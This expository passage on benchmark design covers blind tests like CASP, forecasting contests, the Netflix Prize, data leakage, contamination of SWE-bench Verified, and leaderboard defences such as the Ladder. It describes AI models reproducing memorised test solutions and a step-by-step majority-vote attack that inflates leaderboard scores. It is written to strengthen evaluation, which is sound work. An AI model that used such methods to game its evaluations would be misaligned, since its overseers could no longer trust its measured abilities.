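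### Protein structures that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers have long tried to predict this shape from the amino acid sequence. Early papers usually tested a method on proteins whose structures were already public, so readers couldn't tell how much knowledge of the answer had influenced the prediction. In 1994 John Moult and other structural biologists started a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years.

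CASP relies on the delay between solving a structure and publishing it. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have just solved or expect to solve within a few months. The organisers publish only the amino-acid sequences. Automatic prediction servers have about three days to respond, and teams of people have about three weeks. Each team can submit up to five models of a protein but must name its first choice. Independent assessors, who do not know which team made which prediction, then compare the models with the experimental structures.

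Their best-known metric is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Software lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts how many amino acids end up close to their true positions:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within $d$ ångströms of its true position, using the best possible alignment for each distance. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. A perfect model scores 100.

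The four distances keep one bad region from ruining the score. Suppose a model places 90 of a protein's 100 amino acids within half an ångström, but the last ten form a loose tail that is 20 ångströms off. All four percentages are 90, so the model scores 90. A second model puts every amino acid 6.3 ångströms from its true position. It scores 25 because its amino acids are within only the largest of the four distances. An older metric, the root-mean-square distance, gives both models the same error of about 6.3 ångströms, although the first is much more useful.

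Progress was slow for years, especially on proteins unlike any with a known structure. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind entered AlphaFold, which used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids and then searched for a shape that fitted them. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior et al., 2020) reports that AlphaFold produced accurate models for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next-best team.

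DeepMind redesigned the system for 2020 so that the network produced the structure directly. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest group. Moult had informally treated a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error in backbone position of about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

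Other biologists accepted this result quickly because the assessors were independent and the structures were unpublished. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as the first for research driven by benchmarks. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credits the jump at CASP to new ideas and energy from machine learning. He also argues that shared data, shared code and open challenges have done more for such fields than deep learning has. CASP cannot settle this, since it shows which entry predicted best but not what would have happened without CASP. AlphaFold also depended on a public archive of about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had built up over decades.

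A CASP round usually has fewer than a hundred targets, and they are far from a random sample because they are proteins that laboratories happened to be studying and managed to solve. The experimental answers can also be uncertain, and when predictions are about as accurate as experiments, a low score doesn't show which of the two is wrong. On one 2020 target, whose structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance, the best prediction scored only 47. In *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the measurements, using AlphaFold's model as a guide.

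After 2020 the organisers turned to harder problems. The 2022 round added RNA structures and the binding of small molecules to proteins. In 2024 teams also had to predict protein complexes, sometimes without being told how many copies of each protein they contained. Other tasks covered molecules that take more than one shape and the binding strength of drug-like molecules. Most leading teams now build on AlphaFold for single proteins, but the best RNA predictions in 2024 still relied heavily on human experts and on similar known structures.

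### Forecasts of data the organiser already has

Spyros Makridakis began his forecasting competitions after an argument with statisticians. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series of business and economic data and found that simple methods did at least as well as complex ones. Several statisticians replied that Makridakis and Hibon had probably used the complex methods badly.

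Makridakis responded in 1982 with a contest, later known as M1, in which experts ran the methods themselves. It used 1,001 time series. He withheld the last six values of each yearly series, the last eight of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one, and the experts had to forecast them. Obtaining the answers this way takes much less work than judging documents or solving protein structures, because they are already in the data.

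The simple methods did well again. One of them was exponential smoothing, which updates the previous forecast $\hat{y}_t$ using the latest value $y_t$:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_t.$$

If the last forecast was 100, the actual value was 110 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the next forecast is 103. With a seasonal adjustment, methods of this kind were about as accurate as the Box-Jenkins approach, in which an analyst chooses suitable equations for each series. Averaging the forecasts of several methods worked better than most of the methods alone. The ranking depended on the metric and on how far ahead the methods forecast.

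The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series, and its results appeared in 2000. The most accurate entry was a new method called Theta, whose published description looked fairly complicated. *Unmasking the Theta method* (Hyndman and Billah, 2003) proved that it was equivalent to exponential smoothing plus a trend half as steep as a straight line fitted to the series.

Machine learning did better in M4, which ran in 2018 with 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. The runner-up averaged nine statistical methods, using machine learning to choose the weights. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M4 Competition* that Smyl's error was about 9% lower than that of a plain average of three exponential-smoothing methods. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse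 than this average.

Two years later, in M5, machine learning won outright. About 5,500 teams entered through Kaggle to forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, along with totals for departments, stores and states. The winner, a student named YeonJun In, averaged several models built with LightGBM, a program that fits a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. According to *M5 accuracy competition* (2022), by the same three organisers, the winning error was about 22% lower than that of the best standard method, a version of exponential smoothing. Only about 7.5% of the teams beat that method.

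### Whether the choice of series picked the winners

Critics have long argued that the organisers' choices of data and metric decided these results. Their case is strongest for the data, because most series in the early competitions were short, many with fewer than 100 values, which gives a complex method little to learn from. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2019) tested this on 90 longer series by varying how much of each one the methods could use. The statistical methods did better with little data, but machine learning overtook them as the amount grew.

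M4 had far more series, but 95% of them were yearly, quarterly or monthly. Fry and Brundage (2020), in *The M4 forecasting competition*, objected that the series did not resemble much of what businesses now need to forecast. M5 addressed this with daily sales, related products, prices and a calendar of events, all of which suit a program that learns from many series together. Because so much changed at once, comparing M4 with M5 doesn't show how much machine learning improved in the two years between them.

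One of M4's two metrics divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40%, while a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%, so the metric penalizes overestimates less than underestimates of the same size. Smyl would have won under either metric, so this flaw did not decide first place.

The choice of metric mattered more for M5. Many products sell nothing on most days, so a metric based on absolute errors would have rewarded teams for forecasting zero sales of them, which is useless to a shop that has to order stock. The organisers used squared errors, which reward forecasting the average. They also gave more weight to products that brought in more money. Both choices were sensible for a retailer, but the weighting makes the M5 ranking a poor guide for someone who cares equally about every product.

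Holding back old data also risks leakage, because competitors may find the answers elsewhere. M4's series came largely from public sources, so the organisers removed details that could identify them. M6, which ran in 2022 and 2023, avoided the problem by asking for monthly forecasts of the future performance of 100 stocks and funds. Current forecasting contests for AI systems similarly ask about future world events.

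### Where the answers come from

| | Document search (TREC) | Protein structure (CASP) | Forecasting (M1 to M5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the answers | Assessors who read the pooled documents | Laboratories that solve the structures | Public statistics, or a company's records |
| How the answers stay hidden | Nobody makes the judgments until the teams have submitted | The laboratories delay publication | The organisers withhold the latest values |
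| Who judges | Assessors decide what is relevant, and NIST computes the scores | Independent experts, using GDT_TS and other metrics | The organisers or a platform, using a fixed formula |
| Main weakness | Good results outside the pool count as wrong | Few targets, chosen by what laboratories can solve | The choice of series can favour one kind of method |

In all three fields, the answers become public after the contest. Later researchers can then easily test new methods on the same data, but no independent party oversees those tests.

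## Keeping the test set hidden

A referee can hide a test set by withholding the answers, by withholding the questions as well, or by asking about things nobody knows yet. Stricter hiding leaves fewer routes for leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches a method before scoring, but it also costs more and makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Answers, inputs and code

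The simplest arrangement is to publish the test inputs and keep only the answers hidden. The referee needs little more than an answer key and a scoring script, and competitors can't train on the answers. But they can label the inputs by hand and submit the labels as a model's predictions. At ten seconds per image, labelling 1,000 images takes under three hours. Many contests therefore ask the winners for their code, to check that a program made the predictions. Competitors also have to trust the referee to have the right answers and not to share them with a favoured team.

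If the referee withholds the inputs until scoring, entrants can't label them by hand. Tests of large language models often work this way, with the referee sending each question to a model on its developer's computers and collecting the reply. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) point out in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that this gives the developer a copy of the questions. Most developers offer settings that prevent storage, but the referee must trust everyone who handles the data to follow them without error. Sculley and colleagues therefore suggest treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet.

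Competitors also need to trust the organization that runs the test. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had paid for the problems, could see most of them along with their solutions. The two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, but rival developers could not check this.

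The strictest arrangement is for teams to hand over their code and the referee to run it. Kaggle runs this code on computers without network access, so it can't send the test questions out. The referee has to supply the computing power, and teams may not find out why their program failed on a hidden question. Companies that keep their models secret are unlikely to submit them, so these contests mostly compare models that anyone can download.

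### The Netflix Prize

Competitors want to know how they are doing before the contest ends, but a team that gets repeated scores on a test set can learn about it. Organizers therefore usually split the hidden data. Scores on one part appear on the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the other part decide the final ranking.

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, used such a split in the contest it opened in October 2006. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 500,000 customers had given to nearly 20,000 films. It held back about three million more. Teams received the customer, film and date for each of these and had to predict the rating. The metric was the root-mean-square error,

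$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i-\hat{r}_i)^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the actual rating, $\hat{r}_i$ the prediction and $m$ the number of ratings. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, had an error of 0.9525 stars on the half that would decide the prize. The first team to improve on it by 10%, which meant reaching 0.8572, would win $1 million.

Each team submitted predictions for all three million ratings, but Netflix used only half of them to compute leaderboard scores and did not reveal which half. A team could therefore tune its predictions to that half only by trial and error, and such tuning would not help on the other half.

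Because scoring was automatic, Netflix could accept entries from anyone, and more than 5,000 teams sent in over 40,000 submissions. *Netflix Prize*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes one entrant, a software developer with the screen name Simon Funk who was backpacking around New Zealand. Funk's method gave each customer and each film a short list of numbers and predicted a rating from how well the two lists matched. It put him in fourth place, and after he explained it on his blog, virtually all the serious competitors used parts of it.

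In June 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed 10% improvement on the public half, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Many of its rivals merged into one team, The Ensemble, which finished first on the public leaderboard with 10.10%, against 10.09% for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. On the private half, both teams had an error of 0.8567. The rules broke ties by submission time, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

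Netflix never used the full winning system. Two of its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort, partly because the company had moved from mailing DVDs to streaming. Netflix did use two methods from the team that had led in 2007, one of them related to Funk's. A blend of the two had an error of about 0.88, achieving roughly three-quarters of the improvement that the final winners got by combining hundreds of models.

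The released data also put customers' privacy at risk. Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers, but in 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that this gave little protection. They found that knowing eight films a customer had rated, with rough dates, was enough to pick out 99% of the customers in the data, even if two of the films were wrong. They then compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, and identified two of those users with near certainty. Customers sued in 2009, and in March 2010 Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

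Re-identification can also reveal the test answers. In 2011 Kaggle ran a contest to predict which users of an unnamed social network were connected. Narayanan and two colleagues worked out that the network was the photo site Flickr, matched the anonymous users to real accounts, and looked up many of the connections. They won and then published their method.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

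One way to keep test answers hidden is to collect predictions before anyone knows the answers. CASP comes close to this by using unpublished protein structures, and a related Kaggle contest in 2023 went further. Its 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against the functions laboratories had published since.

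Forecasting contests for AI systems also work this way. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran one from January to April 2026 with 173 bots, programs that use language models to search for news and estimate probabilities. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question appeared every two hours, and the bots had an hour and a half to answer it. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

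Metaculus compared the median forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots. It chose those ten by their results on the other questions, because the bots that did best on the 99 would have included some that were merely lucky on them. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score was

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team had given to what actually happened. If the bots said 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots would lose 13 points if the event happened and gain 41 if it did not. This is how the professionals could do better on 64% of the questions but finish only slightly ahead on average.

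| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots improved most between the middle of 2025 and spring 2026. The 95% confidence intervals for those two seasons, −28.6 to −11.4 and −4.9 to 2.4, don't overlap, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although easier questions could account for some of the improvement. In both 2026 seasons, the difference between the teams was too small to distinguish from chance. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in summer.

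Other contests have had similar results. ForecastBench, which also uses questions about future events, reported in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Researchers don't yet know how well it does on other kinds, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Questions like this are harder to score, because if the election goes the other way, there is no answer to compare with the forecast.

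These contests are slow, and some questions prove unusable. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in spring. Competitors have to trust Metaculus to write clear questions and judge the outcomes fairly, even though it enters dozens of its own bots (which can't win prizes). Nobody can fairly repeat the contest with a newer model, since the answers are now in the news.

### How answers leak anyway

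Data can reveal the answers even when the referee keeps them secret. Sculley and colleagues describe several cases from Kaggle. In one contest, teams had to identify which recordings of radio telescope noise had an artificial "alien" signal added. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time, so the files' timestamps revealed the answers. The recordings with added signals also had very slightly different averages, because the program that made the signals stored numbers less precisely. In a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper with a graph and summary statistics of the test data.

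Leakage is also common in scientific research, where authors usually test their own models. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts it into eight types. A hidden test set with a neutral referee prevents some of these, but most depend on how the organiser put the data together.

| Type of leakage | Example | Does a hidden test set prevent it? |
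|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on its own training data | Yes |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling in missing values with averages from both | Only if the inputs are hidden too |
| Choosing input variables with the test data | Picking the genes that best separate sick from healthy people in the whole dataset | Yes |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray in both sets | No |
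| Inputs that give away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs | No |
| Training on the future | Predicting 2010 with a model trained on data from 2015 | No |
| Related training and test items | Scans of the same patient in both sets | No |
| An unrepresentative test set | Leaving out the borderline cases | No |

Some of these errors look harmless but have large effects. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives an example with 50 people in two equal groups and 5,000 random measurements unrelated to the groups, so no method can do better than a coin toss. In the example, a researcher picks the 100 measurements that best separate the groups among all 50 people, and only then divides the people into training and test sets. In simulations, the measured error of a simple method averaged 3% instead of 50%, because the researcher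 had already used the test answers to choose the measurements.

Kapoor and Narayanan combined 20 reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, and counted 329 affected papers. The count fell to 294 in the 2023 journal version. One review found problems in all 62 of the radiology papers it covered. Others found them in all 30 papers in computer security and in 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology. These figures don't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors.

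They also tested the effect of leakage in one field, civil war prediction. Several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of these claims failed because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone.

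### Contamination

Contamination is leakage through a large model's training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, which may include test questions and their answers. In older contests, everyone trained on data the organiser supplied, but organisers often do not know what language models were trained on, and the developers may not know exactly either. Sculley and colleagues say that every major language model they tested had detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets.

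A developer can easily search its training data for passages that match the test, but this misses a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites earlier work showing that such searches miss paraphrased test questions. Some benchmarks include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for to remove the files that contain it. This works only if developers cooperate and people who copy the questions also copy the string.

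Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they have to test the model itself to find out whether it was trained on the test questions. One way is to compare its scores on old questions with its scores on similar new ones. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of whether answers stick to a source document, allows a similar comparison because half of its questions are public and the rest are private. A model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it, if the two halves are equally hard.

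Another method, which Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the order of the questions. If a model wasn't trained on a test, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability from the model. A tester can compare the probability the model assigns to the published order with those it assigns to 99 random orders. The published order would rank first by luck only 1% of the time. The tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The method also won't catch a model that was trained on the questions one at a time or in a different order.

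### The end of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes its own fix, and automatic tests check the result. The model is not given the tests, but they and the original fixes are public on the internet, so SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark but not a common task framework.

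Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified to show how good their models were at programming. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

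These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Still, 59.4% of those 138 tasks is 82, or about 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so even a much better model could have legitimately scored only about three points higher.

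Some models had information beyond what the task descriptions gave them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had this parameter.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the right answers and 15 turns to get each model to reproduce what it had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models it questioned could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the exact change to the code from a task's identification number alone.

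This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points that exposure added to their scores. OpenAI was also competing on the benchmark it was abandoning, although the evidence counted against its own models as much as anyone's. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When questioned in the same way about that benchmark, models showed some contamination, but it was rarer and milder, and none could recite a complete fix.

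### Training on the test task

A model can have an advantage even if none of the test questions were in its training data. Developers who know their model will be judged on multiple-choice exams can train it on many other multiple-choice exams. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, because practice is a legitimate way to improve. The problem is that some models get much more of this training than others, and readers can't tell how much from the scores.

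One solution is to give every model the same practice before the test. Researchers fine-tuned 56 language models, training each a little further on the same examples of the task, for a multiple-choice exam in many subjects and a set of school arithmetic problems. Before the fine-tuning, models from after November 2023 scored clearly higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Afterward, the difference disappeared. The newer models had apparently scored higher because they were better prepared for these tests, not because they were better learners.

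Giving models equal practice can also change their ranking. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 50%, but A has seen many practice exams and B has seen none. After both train on the same exams, A might score 66% and B 70%. In a 2025 study of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, Hardt and other colleagues found that rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better once every model had trained on each benchmark's examples.

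This brings back the shared training data of the original common task framework, at least for the last stage of training. It suits a researcher who wants to know which model is the best starting point for further training. For someone who plans to use a model as released, its score before this added training is more useful. Fine-tuning dozens of models is also expensive, and outsiders often can't fine-tune a company's secret models.

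### Fresh contests or repeatable tests

Sculley and colleagues conclude that no published, fixed benchmark can be safe from leakage. They propose that the field rely on contests with deadlines, where every team faces a new task at the same time, before the answers could get into anyone's training data. They would give up reproducibility when it conflicts with protection from leakage. Instead of repeating the same test, they would repeat the process with new tasks and combine the results of many contests, as medical researchers combine trials.

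Although Kaggle and its owner, Google, would benefit from this plan, experience with SWE-bench Verified supports it. Anyone could download that benchmark and reproduce the scores, but reproducing them did not show whether a model had solved a problem or remembered the solution.

On the other hand, OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests only because they had access to them. If a contest never releases its questions, outsiders can't check for such faults. A deadline also excludes any method invented after it. Sculley and colleagues reply that combining the top entries in a Kaggle contest rarely improves on the best one, so contests already get nearly everything out of the data. This is weak evidence, because a combination of existing entries can't include an idea nobody has had yet.

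New tasks also make it hard to measure progress from one year to the next. Cornell's team at TREC addressed this by rerunning old systems on each year's tasks, but that requires working copies of the systems, and companies often withdraw old language models.

Fixed benchmarks remain useful for methods that learn only from the data supplied, because they can't have seen the answers elsewhere. For large language models, a good compromise is to keep the questions secret until the contest is over and then publish everything. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) did this in October 2026 with ten mathematics research problems that had no published solutions. Five AI systems had one attempt at each problem. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers then released the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and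 the code that ran the systems. Outsiders can therefore check the grading. However, ten problems are too few to separate systems of similar ability, and the next round will need new ones.

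## Repeated testing on the same hidden data

Even when a referee keeps the test answers secret, each score reveals a little about them. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A competitor submits a sheet of answers, then changes the first answer and resubmits it. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. By doing this for each question, the competitor could get the whole answer key in about 10,000 submissions, without any model.

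Few competitors would go that far, but many practise a milder form of adaptive reuse, which means choosing the next submission based on earlier scores on the same test set. A team tries a change, keeps it if the score goes up and drops it if the score goes down. Some of the changes it keeps improve the model, but others only happen to suit the particular test items. A team that keeps enough of the latter overfits to the test set, which means that its model's measured error falls but the expected error on new data does not.

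### Submissions fixed in advance

A large number of submissions does little harm if nobody sees a score before choosing them. Suppose competitors hand in $k$ models at once, and the referee scores them all on the same $n$ items. For any one model, the chance that its measured error differs from its expected error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With $k$ models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most $k$ times as large:

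$$\Pr\big[\text{some } |\hat{R}(f_i) - R(f_i)| > \varepsilon\big] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

The worst error therefore grows like the square root of $\log(k)/n$, which is very slow. With 10,000 items, a single score is within 1.4 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. All of 400 scores are within 2.2 points, and all of a million are within 3.0. (These margins are cautious, because the formula has to hold for models of any accuracy.)

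### A majority vote of random guesses

The formula fails as soon as a competitor uses earlier scores to choose the next submission. A competitor who knows nothing about the 10,000 questions can exploit this as follows:

1. Submit 400 sheets of random answers. Each will score close to 50%, typically within half a point.
2. Take every sheet that scored under 50% and flip all its answers. A sheet with 4,960 right answers becomes one with 5,040.
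3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the 400 sheets now give, and submit the result.

After the flipping, the average sheet has about 5,040 right answers, or 50.4%. On a typical question, about 201.6 of the 400 sheets should be right, give or take 10. The majority is right when that number is above 200, which happens about 56% of the time, so the final sheet scores about 56%, although the competitor's accuracy on new questions is still 50%. Changing one answer at a time would be much less efficient, since 400 changes would reveal only 400 answers and bring the score to 52%.

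In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them. That version would score about 54.5% here. They proved that its false gain grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With flipping, the gain is roughly $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$ when $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

| Submissions, on 10,000 items | Largest likely error if all are fixed in advance | False gain from the majority vote |
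|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 12.5 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 28.8 points |

Only the final sheet in this attack depends on earlier scores. The competitor could have written all the random sheets in advance, and the scores for those sheets are accurate. A single adaptive step is enough to produce a badly wrong score.

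The attack would not win a contest that ranks entrants on a private part of the test set, as the Netflix Prize did. Blum and Hardt simulated such a contest with 12,000 answers, using 4,000 for the public leaderboard. The attack produced a strongly inflated public score, but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at 50%. The public leaderboard would still mislead everyone who relied on it during the contest. Kaggle rounded its scores, but only to five decimal places. To interfere with the attack on 4,000 items, it would have had to round to roughly the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

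### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell competitors less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps a record of a team's best error so far and publishes a new one only when it is clearly better:

1. The referee chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point, and starts with no best error.
2. When a submission arrives, the referee computes its error on the hidden data.
3. If this is lower than the current best by more than $\eta$, the referee rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it as the new best.
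4. Otherwise, the referee shows the old best again.

Suppose the best error is 20% and the step is one point. A team that submits a model with an error of 19.4% sees 20% again, as it would with an error of 35%. A model with an error of 18.7% beats the old best by more than a point, so the team sees 19%.

To prove this, Blum and Hardt count the different submissions that the replies could lead to. A team chooses its next submission from the replies it has received, and nearly all of those replies are "no improvement". The error starts at 100% at most and has to fall by at least $\eta$ with each reported improvement, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ improvements. The number of possible sequences of replies is therefore fairly small. Blum and Hardt can then treat every submission that could follow from these sequences as if the team had fixed it in advance, and apply the first formula above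 to all of them.

With a suitable step size, the published best error is very likely to be within a constant multiple of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the lowest expected error among the submissions so far. For 400 submissions and 10,000 items, this expression is about 0.11 before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee allows a larger error than the six points that the majority vote gains. Its advantage is that it barely worsens with use. For 40,000 submissions the expression is still only about 0.13. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, so some room for improvement remains.

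Earlier work had shown that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen submissions. The Ladder avoids this limit by guaranteeing the accuracy of only the best score.

A good step size is hard to choose before a contest begins, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without one. It compares each new submission, item by item, with the previous best and publishes the new score only if the improvement is larger than its standard error. In their simulation, this version kept the bias from a majority-vote attack small, even after they adapted the attack to it. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, where it changed the top ten only slightly. The submissions that changed places were too close to rank reliably. On the private data, the leading submission was significantly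 better than only two of the next nine.

A team with many accounts can get around the Ladder by collecting separate replies on each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which makes extra accounts useless. The Ladder also prevents honest teams from telling whether a small change helped.

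### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy, the reusable holdout, in 2015. A holdout is a test set that researchers keep apart from the training data. The referee computes each model's score on both the training data and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the referee reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the referee reports the holdout score with random noise added. The threshold is also slightly random, and the referee has to stop after a set number of noisy answers.

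The noise ensures that no single test item has much effect on what a competitor sees, so competitors can't learn enough about individual items to overfit to them. This works well when most models do about equally well on the training and test sets. But many neural networks get nearly all their training items right, so their two scores would differ almost every time and the supply of noisy answers would soon run out.

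### ImageNet, tested again

These results describe what a determined competitor could do. Several studies have looked for the same effect in ordinary research by testing old models on new data.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had by then spent almost ten years tuning models on the original images. The team collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals, and paid people online to check them using nearly the same instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

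Recht and colleagues split the change in error from the old test set $S$ to the new one $S'$ into three parts. Here $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of images behind the two test sets, and $L$ is a model's error:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first part comes from adapting models to the old test set. The second comes from the new images being from a slightly different population. The third is chance, which on 10,000 images is at most about one point, so it can't explain the drop.

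To separate the first two parts, they compared old and new models. If researchers had been overfitting for years, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Instead, later models tended to lose slightly less. The new accuracy was close to a straight-line function of the old,

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points, so an improvement of one point on the old images came with 1.1 points on the new ones. The ranking also largely held. The model in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth place rose to first, but AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, stayed 64th. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

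Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder. They made two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that a larger share of the online workers had accepted as examples of the category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the set with the most widely accepted images and 12 points lower on the main new set. Although all the images had correct labels, this seemingly minor choice in preparing the data moved the average by 14 points. Acceptance rates do not fully explain the drop, because workers had accepted images in the main new set about as often as the original ones.

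The experiment did not rule out one kind of overfitting, in which tuning inflates every model's score by about the same amount. This would have left the ranking unchanged, and later models would have looked no worse than earlier ones. Ruling it out requires new test items from exactly the same population as the old ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

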